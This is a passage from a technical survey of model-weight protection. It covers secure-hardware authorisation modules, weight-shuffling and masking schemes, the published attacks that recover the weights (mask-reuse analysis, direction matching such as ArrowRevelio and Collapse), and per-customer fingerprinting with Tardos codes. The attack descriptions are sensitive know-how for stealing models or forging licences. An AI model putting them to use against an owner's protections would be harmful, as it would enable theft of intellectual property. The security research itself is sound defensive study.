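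Withholding a module has a limit too, because it removes only what the rest of the model can't do. Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and gave some topics their own modules. With one topic's module switched off, the model still predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model does after 61% of its training. A model that had never seen the topic did about the same, at 65%. Both models had evidently learned most of what they needed from stories on other topics.

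A developer also cannot withhold a module that the customer has to run. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) describes a method that instead scrambles the activations inside an adapted model unless the user supplies the right key. In tests on models with one to three billion parameters, users without the key got unusable text. The tests did not include an attacker who edits the scrambling code.

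An attacker can replicate an adapter even if its files are kept secret. *StolenLoRA* (2025) reports that an attacker can train a surrogate of an adapted image model using the model's outputs on synthetic images. A customer with a valid token could try something similar against a revealing adapter, while someone without a token could copy only the secure one.

The training process can also expose an adapter. Sometimes one company owns the model and another owns the data, and they use a cryptographic or similar protocol to fine-tune the model without revealing the model or the data to each other. *VeilTune* (2026) reports that the intermediate results of three such protocols gave the data owner enough information to copy the model owner's adapter. *SecureGate* avoids this risk for the revealing adapter, because each organisation trains it entirely on its own machines.

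## Authorisation modules in secure hardware

When an owner must install the whole model on a customer's machine, secure hardware may still keep a small part of the model secret. Several designs use that part to control access to the rest.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), such as Intel's SGX, AMD's SEV or Arm's TrustZone, is meant to hide its contents even from the machine's operating system. It can also prove what software it is running. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes how the machine signs a report on its own state with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The model's owner can check that report before sending any secrets.

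If the whole model fitted inside a TEE, a gate as simple as the signature check in Cheng and colleagues' wrapper would be enough, because the customer could no longer edit the wrapper or call the model without it. But many TEEs are far too small. TrustZone typically offers 16 to 64 megabytes of secure memory, according to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026). A single weight matrix from LLaMA-3 8B, a fairly small language model, takes up 112 megabytes. Most TEEs also lack a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that makes large multiplications fast.

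Early designers therefore put a few layers in the TEE, or lightly disguised the weights, and ran the rest on the ordinary GPU. An attacker can copy whatever is on the GPU and retrain the missing parts. Li and colleagues tested four such designs against an attacker with less than 1% of the training data. On average, the attacker's surrogate models were 1.73 to 2.23 times as accurate as surrogates built by someone who knew only the model's architecture. With no protection, they were 2.50 times as accurate.

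### Shuffled weights and a module that reorders

Li and colleagues' own scheme is TransLinkGuard (2024), described earlier, in which a small authorisation module in the TEE reorders the activations to match the shuffled weights on the GPU.

Suppose a layer multiplies the input (1, 2, 3) by the weights (4, 5, 6) and adds up the results:

1×4 + 2×5 + 3×6 = 32.

The owner moves the last weight to the front and releases (6, 4, 5). A thief who runs the layer on the original input gets

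1×6 + 2×4 + 3×5 = 29,

which is wrong. The module knows the secret order, so it rearranges the input to (3, 1, 2), and the GPU calculates

3×6 + 1×4 + 2×5 = 32.

The same thing works for a whole weight matrix W. If π is a matrix that reorders a list and πᵀ is the one that restores it, then

(xπ)(πᵀW) = xW.

Each transformer layer uses its own secret ordering of the activations, and the module converts them from one ordering to the next as they pass through the model. This takes very little computation. In Li and colleagues' tests, the trusted execution environment (TEE) did less than 0.1% of the model's arithmetic.

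The owner makes this gate by picking permutations at random and applying them to a finished model, which requires no training data or loss function. Rounding changed accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points in the reported tests, whereas most trained locks slightly reduce accuracy for authorised users. However, an attacker who recovers the permutations can restore the owner's original weights exactly.

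Li and colleagues argue that nobody can recover the shuffled weights because there are too many possible orders to guess. Three numbers have only six possible orders, but each list in LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 numbers, and the count of possible orders has more than 13,000 digits. A blind guess is therefore hopeless, but as with the 32-bit key in LymphNode, this shows little about how hard recovery would be for an attacker who has something to compare the weights with.

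### Masks that hide the order

The module must return the rearranged activations to the GPU, where the customer can see them. At one point in each layer, the customer can also see the activations before the module rearranges them. A customer who saw (1, 2, 3) go in and (3, 1, 2) come out would know the secret order.

The module therefore adds a random list of numbers, called a mask, to the input before rearranging it. If the mask is (7, 0, 5), the input becomes (8, 2, 8), and the module rearranges that to (8, 8, 2). The GPU multiplies by the shuffled weights and gets 48 + 32 + 10 = 90. The mask contributes 7×4 + 0×5 + 5×6 = 58 of this, which the module subtracts to recover 32.

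A mask that the module uses once and discards is a one-time pad, a form of encryption that nobody can break if the masks are truly random. The same input produces different numbers on the GPU each time, so an observer can't learn the order from them.

Li and colleagues claim that this gives "black-box-level" protection, meaning that the weights on the GPU do not help an attacker. On average, surrogates built from TransLinkGuard's shuffled weights were 1.01 times as accurate as those built by an attacker who knew only the architecture. On school mathematics problems, the surrogate of LLaMA2-7B got 0.47% right, compared with 42.68% for the unprotected model.

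They also tried an attack designed for their own scheme, in which the attacker trains a replacement for the module and the layer next to it. This raised the score on the mathematics problems to 5.29%, still far below the original score. But in all the attacks they describe, the attacker starts from the shuffled weights and trains them further. The attacker never compares those weights with the public model that the owner started from, and vulnerability to that comparison later proved to be the scheme's main weakness.

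### When the masks repeat

Another problem with the masks is that someone has to multiply them by the weights to get numbers like the 58 in the example. With a full-sized matrix, this is the same heavy calculation that the TEE was supposed to avoid. Li and colleagues suggest that the owner or the TEE can do it in advance.

That would require a new mask in every layer for every token, according to Saini and colleagues. For LLaMA-3 8B, a TEE with 128 megabytes could hold at most about 56 masks per layer along with their contributions, so it would run out after about 56 tokens if it never reused a mask. They found that calculating each contribution as needed was 37 to 55 times slower than looking it up. With a prompt of 128 tokens, the user waited 187 seconds for the first word of the answer, compared with 3.61 seconds using lookup.

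The practical shortcut is to store a few base masks, say ten, and mix them in fresh random proportions each time. The module can quickly mix the stored contributions in the same proportions. Yan's SpanKey, described earlier, makes its keys for each request in much the same way.

The resulting masks all look different, but they share a pattern. Suppose there is only one base mask, (2, 1, 4), and the module multiplies it by a random number each time. The first number in the mask is always twice the second. If an observer subtracts twice the second masked number from the first, the mask cancels out, whatever the random multiplier was. With ten base masks and lists of 14,336 numbers, there are 14,326 independent combinations in which the masks cancel out. Together they contain enough information about the activations to reveal how the module rearranged them.

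Saini and colleagues built a version of TransLinkGuard with this shortcut and recovered the permutations exactly. The attack failed completely until the attacker had observed as many masks as there were base masks, and then succeeded every time. Recovering one layer of LLaMA-3 8B took about 6.2 minutes, so all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The reconstructed model scored 82.34% on the mathematics problems, the same as the original. It produced 240 tokens a second instead of 18, because it no longer needed the TEE.

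Storing more base masks only delayed the attack, as did mixing a random subset of them each time. Two other systems, Soter and TSQP, insert test inputs into the GPU's work to detect tampering with the results. These inputs also came from a small fixed set, so an attacker could recognise them, return correct results for them and falsify everything else.

This attacker has more power than one who only watches the GPU, because they can feed the TEE activations of their own choosing. The break works only on reused masks, and TransLinkGuard as originally described uses a new mask each time. An owner could keep using new masks, but answers would then take three minutes to begin, and few customers would wait that long.

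### Directions that survive the shuffle

Fresh masks would not have saved the scheme anyway. They hide the activations, while the shuffled weights sit on the GPU in plain view.

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied schemes that disguise weights by shuffling them, scaling them or both. A weight matrix is a collection of vectors, each with hundreds or thousands of numbers. Shuffling reorders whole vectors, and scaling multiplies all the numbers in a vector by the same amount. Designers chose these operations because they take little computation to undo inside a TEE. But neither changes a vector's direction (the proportions between its numbers).

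Fine-tuning hardly changes the directions either, so an attacker who has the public base model can match each shuffled vector to its original position. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of agreement between two directions, is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are at right angles.

Wang and colleagues tested their attack, ArrowMatch, on four kinds of model and five disguises. The attacker had less than 1% of the training data, which was used to correct the vectors' lengths. The attack's surrogates were 1.67 times as accurate as a black-box attacker's, compared with 1.70 times when the model had no protection. So a scheme that had appeared to give black-box-level protection gave almost none once the attacker used the public model.

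Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) find in *SoK*, a survey of AI on mobile devices, that many published attacks rely on strong assumptions about how developers deploy their models. ArrowMatch's main assumption is that the owner fine-tuned a public model that the attacker can identify. This is true of a great many commercial models, but not of El Feghali and colleagues' tiered models, which have no public original to match them against.

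### One shared direction

Wang and colleagues proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, in the same paper. It adds a different multiple of one hidden vector v to every weight vector before the shuffle:

w̄ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

Here wᵢ is an original weight vector, and pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers that differ for each vector. The hidden vector is a random mixture of the layer's own weight vectors, and adding it changes each weight vector's direction. Because there is only one hidden vector, the TEE can correct the output with one small multiplication per layer instead of a full one.

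The ArrowMatch attack caused only about 10% more leakage against ArrowCloak than an attack on a model that ran entirely inside the TEE. On a real SGX machine, inference with ArrowCloak was 2.83 times faster than running the whole model in the TEE.

In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* described ArrowRevelio, an attack on ArrowCloak. ArrowCloak is vulnerable because it moves every weight vector along the same hidden direction, though by different distances. An attacker who ignores that direction sees the vectors as they were before ArrowCloak moved them.

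Suppose fine-tuning changes a public vector from (3, 4, 1) to (3.1, 4, 1). The owner doubles the changed vector to get (6.2, 8, 2), then adds nine times a simple hidden vector, (0, 0, 1), to get (6.2, 8, 11). The table compares this result with the right public vector and with an unrelated one, (4, 1, 3).

| What the attacker compares | Similarity to the right vector | Similarity to the wrong vector |
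|---|---|---|
| Scaled only: (6.2, 8, 2) | 0.9999 | 0.74 |
| With the hidden vector added: (6.2, 8, 11) | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Third number ignored: (6.2, 8) | 0.9999 | 0.79 |

ArrowMatch fails because adding the hidden vector makes the wrong match look better than the right one. If the attacker ignores the third number, the right match looks better again. A real hidden direction does not line up with a single coordinate, but the attacker can ignore it in the same way, and a list of 768 numbers loses very little information when one direction is removed.

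The attacker doesn't know the hidden direction in advance but can estimate it, because ArrowCloak adds it to every vector in the matrix, making it by far the strongest pattern the released vectors share. In the three models where the researchers measured the error in their estimate, it never exceeded 0.032 degrees.

After matching 99.92% to 100% of the shuffled vectors, the attack rebuilt classifiers that gave the same answer as the protected ones on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. Their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 percentage points. Attacking BERT-base, a small language model, took under 12 seconds. The attack rebuilt two image generators less exactly. In emoji examples, the rebuilt generator's images kept the main subject but differed in details such as accessories and backgrounds.

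ArrowRevelio needs no queries or labelled data, so it requires less of the attacker than ArrowMatch does, but it depends on having the right public model. When a protected GPT-2 was compared with a version that someone else had pretrained separately, only 0.09% of the vectors were matched. The rebuilt model was right 51.83% of the time on a task with two possible answers, barely better than guessing. An attacker can avoid this mistake by trying several public models, since the right one produced far clearer matches than the wrong one.

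### Adding more hidden directions

An obvious response is to use many hidden directions instead of one. A test of this used a BERT-base model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In this test, the model's weight vectors have 768 numbers, so they allow 768 independent directions. The last column shows how much computation the TEE must do to correct the outputs, as a share of the computation needed to run all the protected multiplications inside the TEE.

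| Hidden directions | Vectors matched | Agreement with the protected model | Work in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

Hiding more directions barely affected the matching, because even with 512 hidden the attacker has 256 left to compare. It did make the rebuilt model worse, because the attacker can't separate the owner's weights from the mask along the hidden directions and so loses a larger part of each vector. With 512 hidden, the rebuilt model agreed with the original about half the time, as random guessing would.

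By then the defence is pointless, because the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would running the protected layers itself. At 256 directions the owner saves only half the work, and the attacker's copy still agrees with the original about three-quarters of the time. That agreement rate may be too low, because the attacker in this test had no labelled data, and fine-tuning the damaged copy on a few hundred examples might repair much of the damage.

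The computation figures are counts of arithmetic operations rather than running times, which would depend on the hardware. Even so, the trade-off looks unfavourable at every point in the table.

### An appeal to a hard problem

Wang and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for ArrowCloak's security as well as experiments. They said that recovering the weights amounted to solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve and use as the basis for many encryption schemes.

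In LWE, all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, say 17. Suppose the secret is the pair (3, 5). Someone picks random coefficients, say (4, 7), and calculates 4×3 + 7×5 = 47, which leaves a remainder of 13. They then add a small random error, say 1, and publish the coefficients with the result, 14. School algebra would recover the secret from a few such equations if they had no errors, but nobody knows an efficient way to do so when the errors are included and the secret has several hundred numbers.

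ArrowCloak's equations can take a similar form:

public weights = locked weights × secret + change made by fine-tuning

In the analogy with the learning with errors (LWE) problem, the public weights correspond to the published results, the locked weights to the coefficients, and the change from fine-tuning to the error. Wang and colleagues concluded that finding the secret must be as hard as solving LWE.

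*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* explains that this does not follow because the argument, which cryptographers call a reduction, runs in the wrong direction. A proof that ArrowCloak is at least as hard as LWE must show that any method of breaking ArrowCloak could also be used to solve LWE. Wang and colleagues showed only that ArrowCloak's equations can look like LWE, but easy problems can also look like hard ones. For example, the travelling salesman problem is very hard for thousands of towns, but anyone can find the shortest route through three.

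ArrowCloak's numbers also don't follow the distributions that make LWE hard, where the coefficients are uniformly random and the errors are independent of them. Its coefficients are disguised weights and its errors are differences between the same weights and the public ones, so the errors are related to the coefficients. The secret is also far from random, because it consists of a shuffle, a list of scales and one shared direction, and ArrowRevelio exploits the shared direction.

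The arithmetic was also wrong. LWE uses whole numbers, so Wang and colleagues multiplied all the weights by a large constant and rounded them, which breaks the equation. For example, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, but multiplying each number by 10 gives 5 × 6 = 30 on one side and 3 on the other. They did not correct for the extra factor or the rounding, as a careful version would.

Wang and colleagues had supported the argument by checking that the changes from fine-tuning follow a bell curve, as LWE's errors often do. In the later researchers' tests, the changes followed a bell curve in all 73 protected layers of BERT-base but in only 1 of 48 in an image classifier. The bell curve made no difference to the attack, which matched every vector in BERT-base.

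A flawed security argument doesn't prove that a scheme is weak, and the researchers say as much. They needed ArrowRevelio to show that. But the argument had given owners a reason to trust ArrowCloak beyond its resistance to one known attack, and without it there was only the test against ArrowMatch. (A later section takes up what designers can prove about locks in general.)

### One weakness in several schemes

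*LoRO*, by Xiong, Sun and colleagues, had already taken the same approach as Wang and colleagues. It describes an attack on earlier schemes and proposes a new mask that resists it. The mask adds a few hidden directions to the weights, which the TEE can remove with little computation.

In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, tried to deal with all such schemes at once. They found that seven published disguises use just four operations, alone or together: shuffling the vectors, scaling them, changing a small number of individual weights, and adding a few hidden directions. They also proved that any sequence of these operations, however long, reduces to a single formula:

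(W + S + L)DΠ

W is the original weight matrix, S changes a few scattered entries, L adds the hidden directions, D scales the vectors and Π shuffles them. Adding more layers of the same operations therefore produces no new kind of transformation.

All four share a weakness because they largely preserve the vectors' directions. Shuffling and scaling don't change the directions, and altering a few of a vector's hundreds of entries barely tilts it. Adding hidden directions leaves the rest of the space unchanged, as ArrowRevelio had already shown for ArrowCloak.

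Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, uses this weakness to rebuild the model. They tested it on ten combinations of model and task, using language models and an image classifier with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker had the public base model and 1% of the labelled training data. The table gives the average accuracy of the attacker's surrogate.

| Scheme | How it disguises the weights | Surrogate's accuracy |
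|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Changes a few entries | 90.54% |
| TSQP | Scales the vectors | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffles the vectors | 90.59% |
| LoRO | Adds hidden directions | 90.63% |
| ArrowCloak | Shuffles, scales and adds a hidden direction | 90.33% |
| All four operations together | – | 89.97% |
| No protection | – | 91.11% |
| Weights entirely inside the TEE | – | 62.51% |

On average the surrogates were 1.45 times as accurate as a black-box attacker's, close to the 1.46 times that an attacker with the unprotected model could reach. Combining all four operations lowered the surrogate's accuracy by less than a point. The results come from single runs on classification tasks, so small differences between the schemes are not reliable, but the gap of nearly 30 points from the last row is far too large to be due to chance.

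Collapse also exploits one of the defenders' precautions. In several of these schemes, the TEE changes its secret numbers every few requests so that an attacker cannot gather many observations made with the same key. But the weights stay the same, so each change gives the attacker another disguised copy of the same matrix. Collapse compares at least four copies to separate the weights from the hidden directions.

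### A repair without an adapted attack

Zhou and colleagues propose a repair that alters the directions of the vectors. Each released vector is a mixture of two original ones, so no original vector appears on its own. They mix the rows of the matrix as well as the columns. The TEE can undo this quickly because each mixture involves few vectors. One block of BERT-base took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak.

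Against this version, Collapse's surrogates averaged 62.23% accuracy, or 1.00 times the black-box figure. Zhou and colleagues state that they ran the existing attack without adapting it to the new defence, and they do not claim general security. ArrowCloak had done almost as well against ArrowMatch, an earlier attack, but an attack designed for ArrowCloak broke it a year later.

The average also slightly understates the attack. In three of the nine tests, the surrogate did worse than a black-box attacker's because the scrambled weights were a poor starting point for training. A sensible attacker would notice this and start from the public model instead. Counting those three results as 1.00 raises the average to about 1.06. In one case, with a small Qwen model that judged reviews, the attack did noticeably better than black-box, reaching 66.94% against 51.17%. This might be chance in a single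 run, or the mixed weights might still carry usable information.

Wang, Guan and colleagues proposed another design in *SLIM* (2026). They too object that the fast disguises are insecure and that the secure ones are slow because they call on the TEE so often. A random mask on every weight would hide the directions completely, but Zhou and colleagues point out that removing its effect would take the TEE as much work as the original multiplication. A fast disguise therefore needs some structure that the TEE can exploit, and so far attackers have been able to exploit it too.

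### The hardware as a separate assumption

An owner doesn't need disguises if the GPU has its own secure hardware. The fiftyfold slowdown applies to TEEs without such a GPU. NVIDIA now sells server GPUs that can run a whole model in isolation, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. The hospital in the earlier example could buy a server with these GPUs and run the owner's model with all its weights hidden. ArrowMatch and its successors still matter for phones and most personal computers, which don't have this hardware yet.

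All the designs and attacks in this section assume that the TEE itself works perfectly, and leave open whether it does. Li and colleagues, Saini and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues all exclude side-channel attacks. This assumption was convenient for the attackers as well as the defenders, since it shows that the schemes fail even when the hardware works as intended.

TEE makers do not design them to resist someone who can open the machine. Sakurai describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a device fitted between the computer's memory modules and their slots. Both exploit the fact that current TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same encrypted text, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. On Intel's systems, an attacker can then extract the key that signs attestation reports and forge reports that an insecure machine is secure.

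Software updates can't fix this, because the encryption is built into the processor. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Sakurai concludes that a robust hardware fix is not realistic for 2026.

Sakurai proposes a certificate that shows which organisation manages a machine. A customer who sends private data to a cloud provider could then check that the computer is in the provider's guarded data centre. This helps when the person who needs protection trusts whoever houses the machine. A model's owner who installs a gate on a customer's computer usually lacks that trust, because the customer houses the machine and is also the suspected thief.

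## Fingerprints that identify each licensee

An owner who can't stop customers from copying a model may still find out which of them leaked it. But if all the customers hold the same key or transform module, the owner can't tell, because any of them could have passed it on. In their 2020 survey, Xue and colleagues noted that many gates could not distinguish one authorised user from another, which left owners exposed to dishonest customers.

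Trusted recipients have leaked models before. Meta released its LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, and it appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days. A year later, the French company Mistral blamed a leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of its early access customers". *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) cites both cases.

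A fingerprint here is a mark that is different for each customer. The owner can put it in the credential or in the model's weights. A marked credential shows whose account is in use, but a thief who has removed the gate no longer needs a credential. A mark in the weights stays with the copy until someone manages to erase it.

### A picture that leaves the classifier unsure

*ActiveGuard* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives each user of an image classifier a different picture to log in with. Classifiers usually give their chosen class a probability, or confidence, close to 1. The owner alters each user's picture until the classifier chooses a particular class with unusually low confidence. One user's picture might be classified as a 4 with a confidence of 0.40, and another's as a 5 with a confidence of 0.20.

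To enrol a user, the owner picks an unused combination of class and confidence and starts from an ordinary image. A program then makes the smallest changes it can to the pixels so that the model ranks that class first, with roughly that confidence.

When the user submits the picture, a control layer at the end of the network checks whether the confidence is within 0.01 of the expected value. If it is, the software reloads the classifier without the control layer. Everyone else gets random answers. Each accepted band is 0.02 wide, so 20 bands fit between 0.10 and 0.50. With ten classes, the scheme can serve 200 users.

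In tests with 30 users, the check accepted 96% to 100% of genuine pictures of handwritten digits and 99% to 100% of genuine CIFAR-10 pictures. It accepted 0.01% to 0.10% of forgeries. The forgeries were 10,000 test images, either unaltered or altered by two standard methods for fooling classifiers.

But none of the forgeries was designed to produce an accepted confidence. Xue and colleagues state that their attacker knows nothing about the mechanism or its settings. An attacker who knows the rule and has the classifier can run the enrolment procedure, which uses no secret key, and should succeed about as often as the owner does.

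An attacker without the classifier can't see its confidence, but could submit images likely to confuse it, such as blends of three objects. If the confidences were spread evenly between 0.10 and 0.50, about 15% of these images would fall within the three bands used in the tests. If all 200 places were taken, the bands would cover the whole range and every such image would pass.

*ActiveGuard* is designed for an online service, where users can't delete the control layer. A thief with the files could load the classifier without that layer, as the software does for authorised users. The weights also contain a 13-digit watermark, but it is the same in every copy, so it can help prove a theft but can't identify the customer responsible.

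### A name hidden in an apple

In *Protecting the Intellectual Properties of Deep Neural Networks with an Additional Class*, Sun, Xue and colleagues (2021) proposed hiding the user's name in a picture. They took 100 photographs of apples, which are not among CIFAR-10's ten classes, and trained the classifier to put them in an eleventh class. Each photograph contained a different name, from "user fp0" to "user fp99".

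Each name is stored in the lowest bits of a picture's pixel values. A value of 150 stays at 150 to store a 0 and becomes 151 to store a 1, a change nobody can see. The name "user fp7" has eight characters of eight bits each, so it takes up 64 pixel values. At login, the software extracts the name and checks it against a list, and the classifier must also recognise the picture as an apple.

All 100 genuine pictures passed. Sun and colleagues didn't test forgery, arguing that it would be difficult for an attacker who doesn't know the method. It is trivial for an attacker who does, because the classifier learns to recognise the apples and ignores the names. A customer could replace the name in their own picture with another customer's, which is easy to guess because the names are numbered. They could then log in as that customer, and the owner would blame an innocent person.

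In *PCPT and ACPT*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2022) criticised the unencrypted names for this reason. They replaced each name with eight characters taken from a hash and tied those characters to the picture, so that they would not work with another. However, their gate is a separate program that a thief could delete, which would also remove any evidence of the customer's identity.

Fan, Fu and colleagues also tried putting the mark in the weights, by fine-tuning each customer's copy to recognise a different set of video frames. This distinguished two customers, but the researchers acknowledge that the method becomes inefficient with many customers because the owner has to train every copy.

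### An identity inside the owner's passport

Cui and colleagues designed Steganographic Passport to avoid that retraining. The owner keeps a secret passport made of ordinary-looking images and trains the model once to match the passport's hash. A separate network, also trained only once, can hide one picture inside another. For each new customer, the owner hides an identity picture in a copy of the passport and sends the customer the result, without changing the model.

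To check a licence, the owner first compares the customer's passport with the original. The owner then uses a secret key, which is also an image, to extract the hidden identity picture and compares it with the one on file. Both comparisons use a similarity score in decibels, which is higher when the images are more alike. The passports must score above 39 dB and the identity pictures above 41 dB.

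The extracted picture scored 41.47 decibels with the right key, an average of 15.68 with keys made of random noise, and an average of 35.89 with other images of the same kind as the key. The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing these results, and the picture extracted with the right key passed by less than half a decibel, so the check might reject some genuine customers.

Two forgery attempts failed in testing. In the first, the attacker altered genuine passports to make them produce the attacker's own identity picture. That picture became clearer over 1,000 rounds of adjustment, but the altered passport became less like the owner's, and the average scores never met both thresholds at once. In the second, the attacker stole the hiding network and tried to construct a false key.

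The owner's signature in the weights was fairly durable too. After fine-tuning on a new task, ResNet-18 models kept 97% of it on average. In one pruning test, removing 80% of the weights left the whole signature intact but reduced accuracy to about 50%.

But that signature is the same in every copy, and customers can run the model without presenting a passport. The passport can therefore only show that its holder has permission, and a leaked copy of the model contains nothing that reveals who leaked it.

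Customers might also be able to average their passports, which would blur the hidden pictures and bring the result closer to the owner's original. Cui and colleagues don't report testing this.

### Building each copy from ready-made adapters

Other researchers had already put customers' identities in the weights. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) describes DeepMarks, which embeds a different code in each copy and can identify small groups of customers who combine their copies. One seven-bit version of the code would serve seven customers and identify groups of up to two. But the owner has to train each copy separately, as with Fan, Fu and colleagues' video frames.

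In 2026, Liu, Shin and Wang removed that burden with PPMoE, a system for mixture-of-experts language models, the type to which Huang and Singh added private experts. Each customer gets a codeword, normally 16 symbols long, with each symbol a number from 0 to 3.

For each position in the codeword, the owner chooses a secret trigger, an odd string such as "zephyrquartz", and reserves four rarely used experts in one layer. When a prompt begins with the trigger, the router should send the prompt's last token to one of those four experts. The expert that receives the token reveals the symbol for that position.

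The owner trains 64 low-rank adapters, one for each of the four symbols at each of the 16 positions. They change the attention weights, which come before the router, and leave the router and the experts alone. To make a customer's copy, the owner adds the 16 adapters that spell the codeword to the original weights W:

W_customer = W + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₆

If codewords were only three symbols long, a customer with the codeword 2-0-3 would get adapter 2 for the first position, adapter 0 for the second and adapter 3 for the third. The adapters are added into the model's weights, so the customer has no separate file to detach.

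Training rewards each adapter for steering the router when its own trigger is present and penalises any effect when the trigger is absent. Adapters that work alone can interfere with each other when combined, so every second training step trains a random combination of 16. The researchers recovered all 50 codewords exactly with these steps, but only 25 without them.

Training the adapters for OLMoE, a model with about 7 billion parameters, took 1.3 hours on one high-end processor. Making each copy then took 0.6 seconds. The 64 adapters can produce 4¹⁶ different copies, or about 4.3 billion.

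An owner who has the weights of a leaked copy can identify it by submitting the triggers and watching the router, or by subtracting the original weights and calculating how much of each adapter is present. In tests on five models, both methods identified every copy, even with 10,000 customers. When only the text of the answers was available, 128 queries per copy recovered 234 of 240 codewords in full.

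The marked models kept 96.9% of the original accuracy on average, and Liu, Shin and Wang call the loss negligible. But one model's score on programming problems fell from 55.8% to 49.9%, and another's on reading comprehension fell from 45.7% to 38.3%.

### When licensees compare their copies

Customers can try to hide their identities by pooling their copies. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, report that averaging the weights of marked image generators can destroy the fingerprints while the generators still produce good images. A well-designed code makes this harder. Suppose Alice and Bob have the following codewords:

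| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Combined copy | 1 | ? | ? | 1 | 0 | ? | 0 | ? |

Licensees who compare their copies can find the four positions where the copies differ and change those marks however they like. They can't find the other four, so those marks remain. *The Blob* (2020) calls this the marking assumption. An innocent customer with random bits has a one in 16 chance of matching all four remaining marks. With 40 shared positions, the chance would be about one in a trillion.

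Larger groups agree on fewer positions, so the owner needs to get more out of each. The mathematician Gábor Tardos devised a code in which the owner secretly decides how common a 1 should be at each position, then draws every customer's bits at random with those odds. When a copy leaks, the owner gives each customer a score. Suppose the leaked copy has a 1 at a position where a fraction p of customers have a 1. Under the usual rule, which *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (2010) sets out, the score for that position is

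√((1 − p)/p) for a customer with a 1,  −√(p/(1 − p)) for a customer with a 0.

If p is 0.1, a customer with a 1 gains 3 points and a customer with a 0 loses a third of a point. A match on a rare mark therefore counts heavily, but an innocent customer still scores zero on average, since 0.1 × 3 equals 0.9 × 1/3. The owner adds the scores over all positions and accuses any customer whose total exceeds a set threshold.

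Tardos proved that this works against any group up to a chosen size, provided the code is long enough. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, showed that about a fifth of his original length is enough in typical uses. For a group of c colluders among U customers, with a probability P of any false accusation, *The Blob* gives a sufficient length of roughly

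(π²/2) · c² · ln(U/P) bits.

A fingerprint based on a Tardos code would need about 2,000 bits to identify one of five colluders among 10,000 customers, with a one in 1,000 chance of a false accusation. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023) applied such codes to image classifiers in *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*.

PPMoE draws its codewords using Tardos's method, but 16 symbols with four possible values amount to only 32 bits. It can still trace groups of colluders because averaging the weights leaves more evidence than the marking assumption allows for. If one of three colluders has a 2 at some position and the others have a 0, the averaged copy contains a third of one adapter and two-thirds of the other. The owner looks for a group of customers whose codewords fit those proportions. With two colluders, each position can show ten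 different results, so 16 positions allow 10¹⁶ patterns, far more than the 50 million pairs among 10,000 customers.

The table shows the largest group in which the owner correctly identified every colluder in every trial. The number in brackets is the largest group in which the owner always identified at least one colluder.

| Codeword | 100 customers | 1,000 customers | 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
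| 8 symbols, 4 values | 5 (8) | 2 (3) | 0 (0) |
| 16 symbols, 4 values | 20 (30) | 8 (8) | 5 (5) |
| 32 symbols, 4 values | 64 (100) | 16 (20) | 8 (8) |
| 12 symbols, 16 values | 64 (100) | 50 (64) | 20 (20) |

Liu, Shin and Wang highlight the groups of 100, but those tests had only 100 customers, so any accusation would have been correct. The results for 10,000 customers are more informative, and groups of five to 20 are still larger than most owners are likely to face.

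These tests cover only the case where colluders average their copies equally and the owner has the resulting weights. *BlackCATT* (2026), which marks models that several organisations train together, also tested colluders who take each layer from a randomly chosen copy, and its tracing still mostly worked. Nobody has reported that test for PPMoE. Colluders with PPMoE copies could also subtract one copy from another, which would cancel out the original model, leave only the adapters that differ, and so show them which weights to attack.

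Fei and colleagues instead make combined copies useless. They shuffle, rescale and change the signs of some weights differently in each copy. Each copy works normally by itself, but the average of two doesn't. With the image generator Stable Diffusion v2, averaging two copies raised a standard measure of error from 23 to 79, where lower is better. Colluders might be able to line up the weights before averaging them, much as attackers matched shuffled weights to a public model in the hardware schemes. Liu, Shin and Wang use a similar alignment to read fingerprints from rearranged language models.

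### Trying to erase the mark

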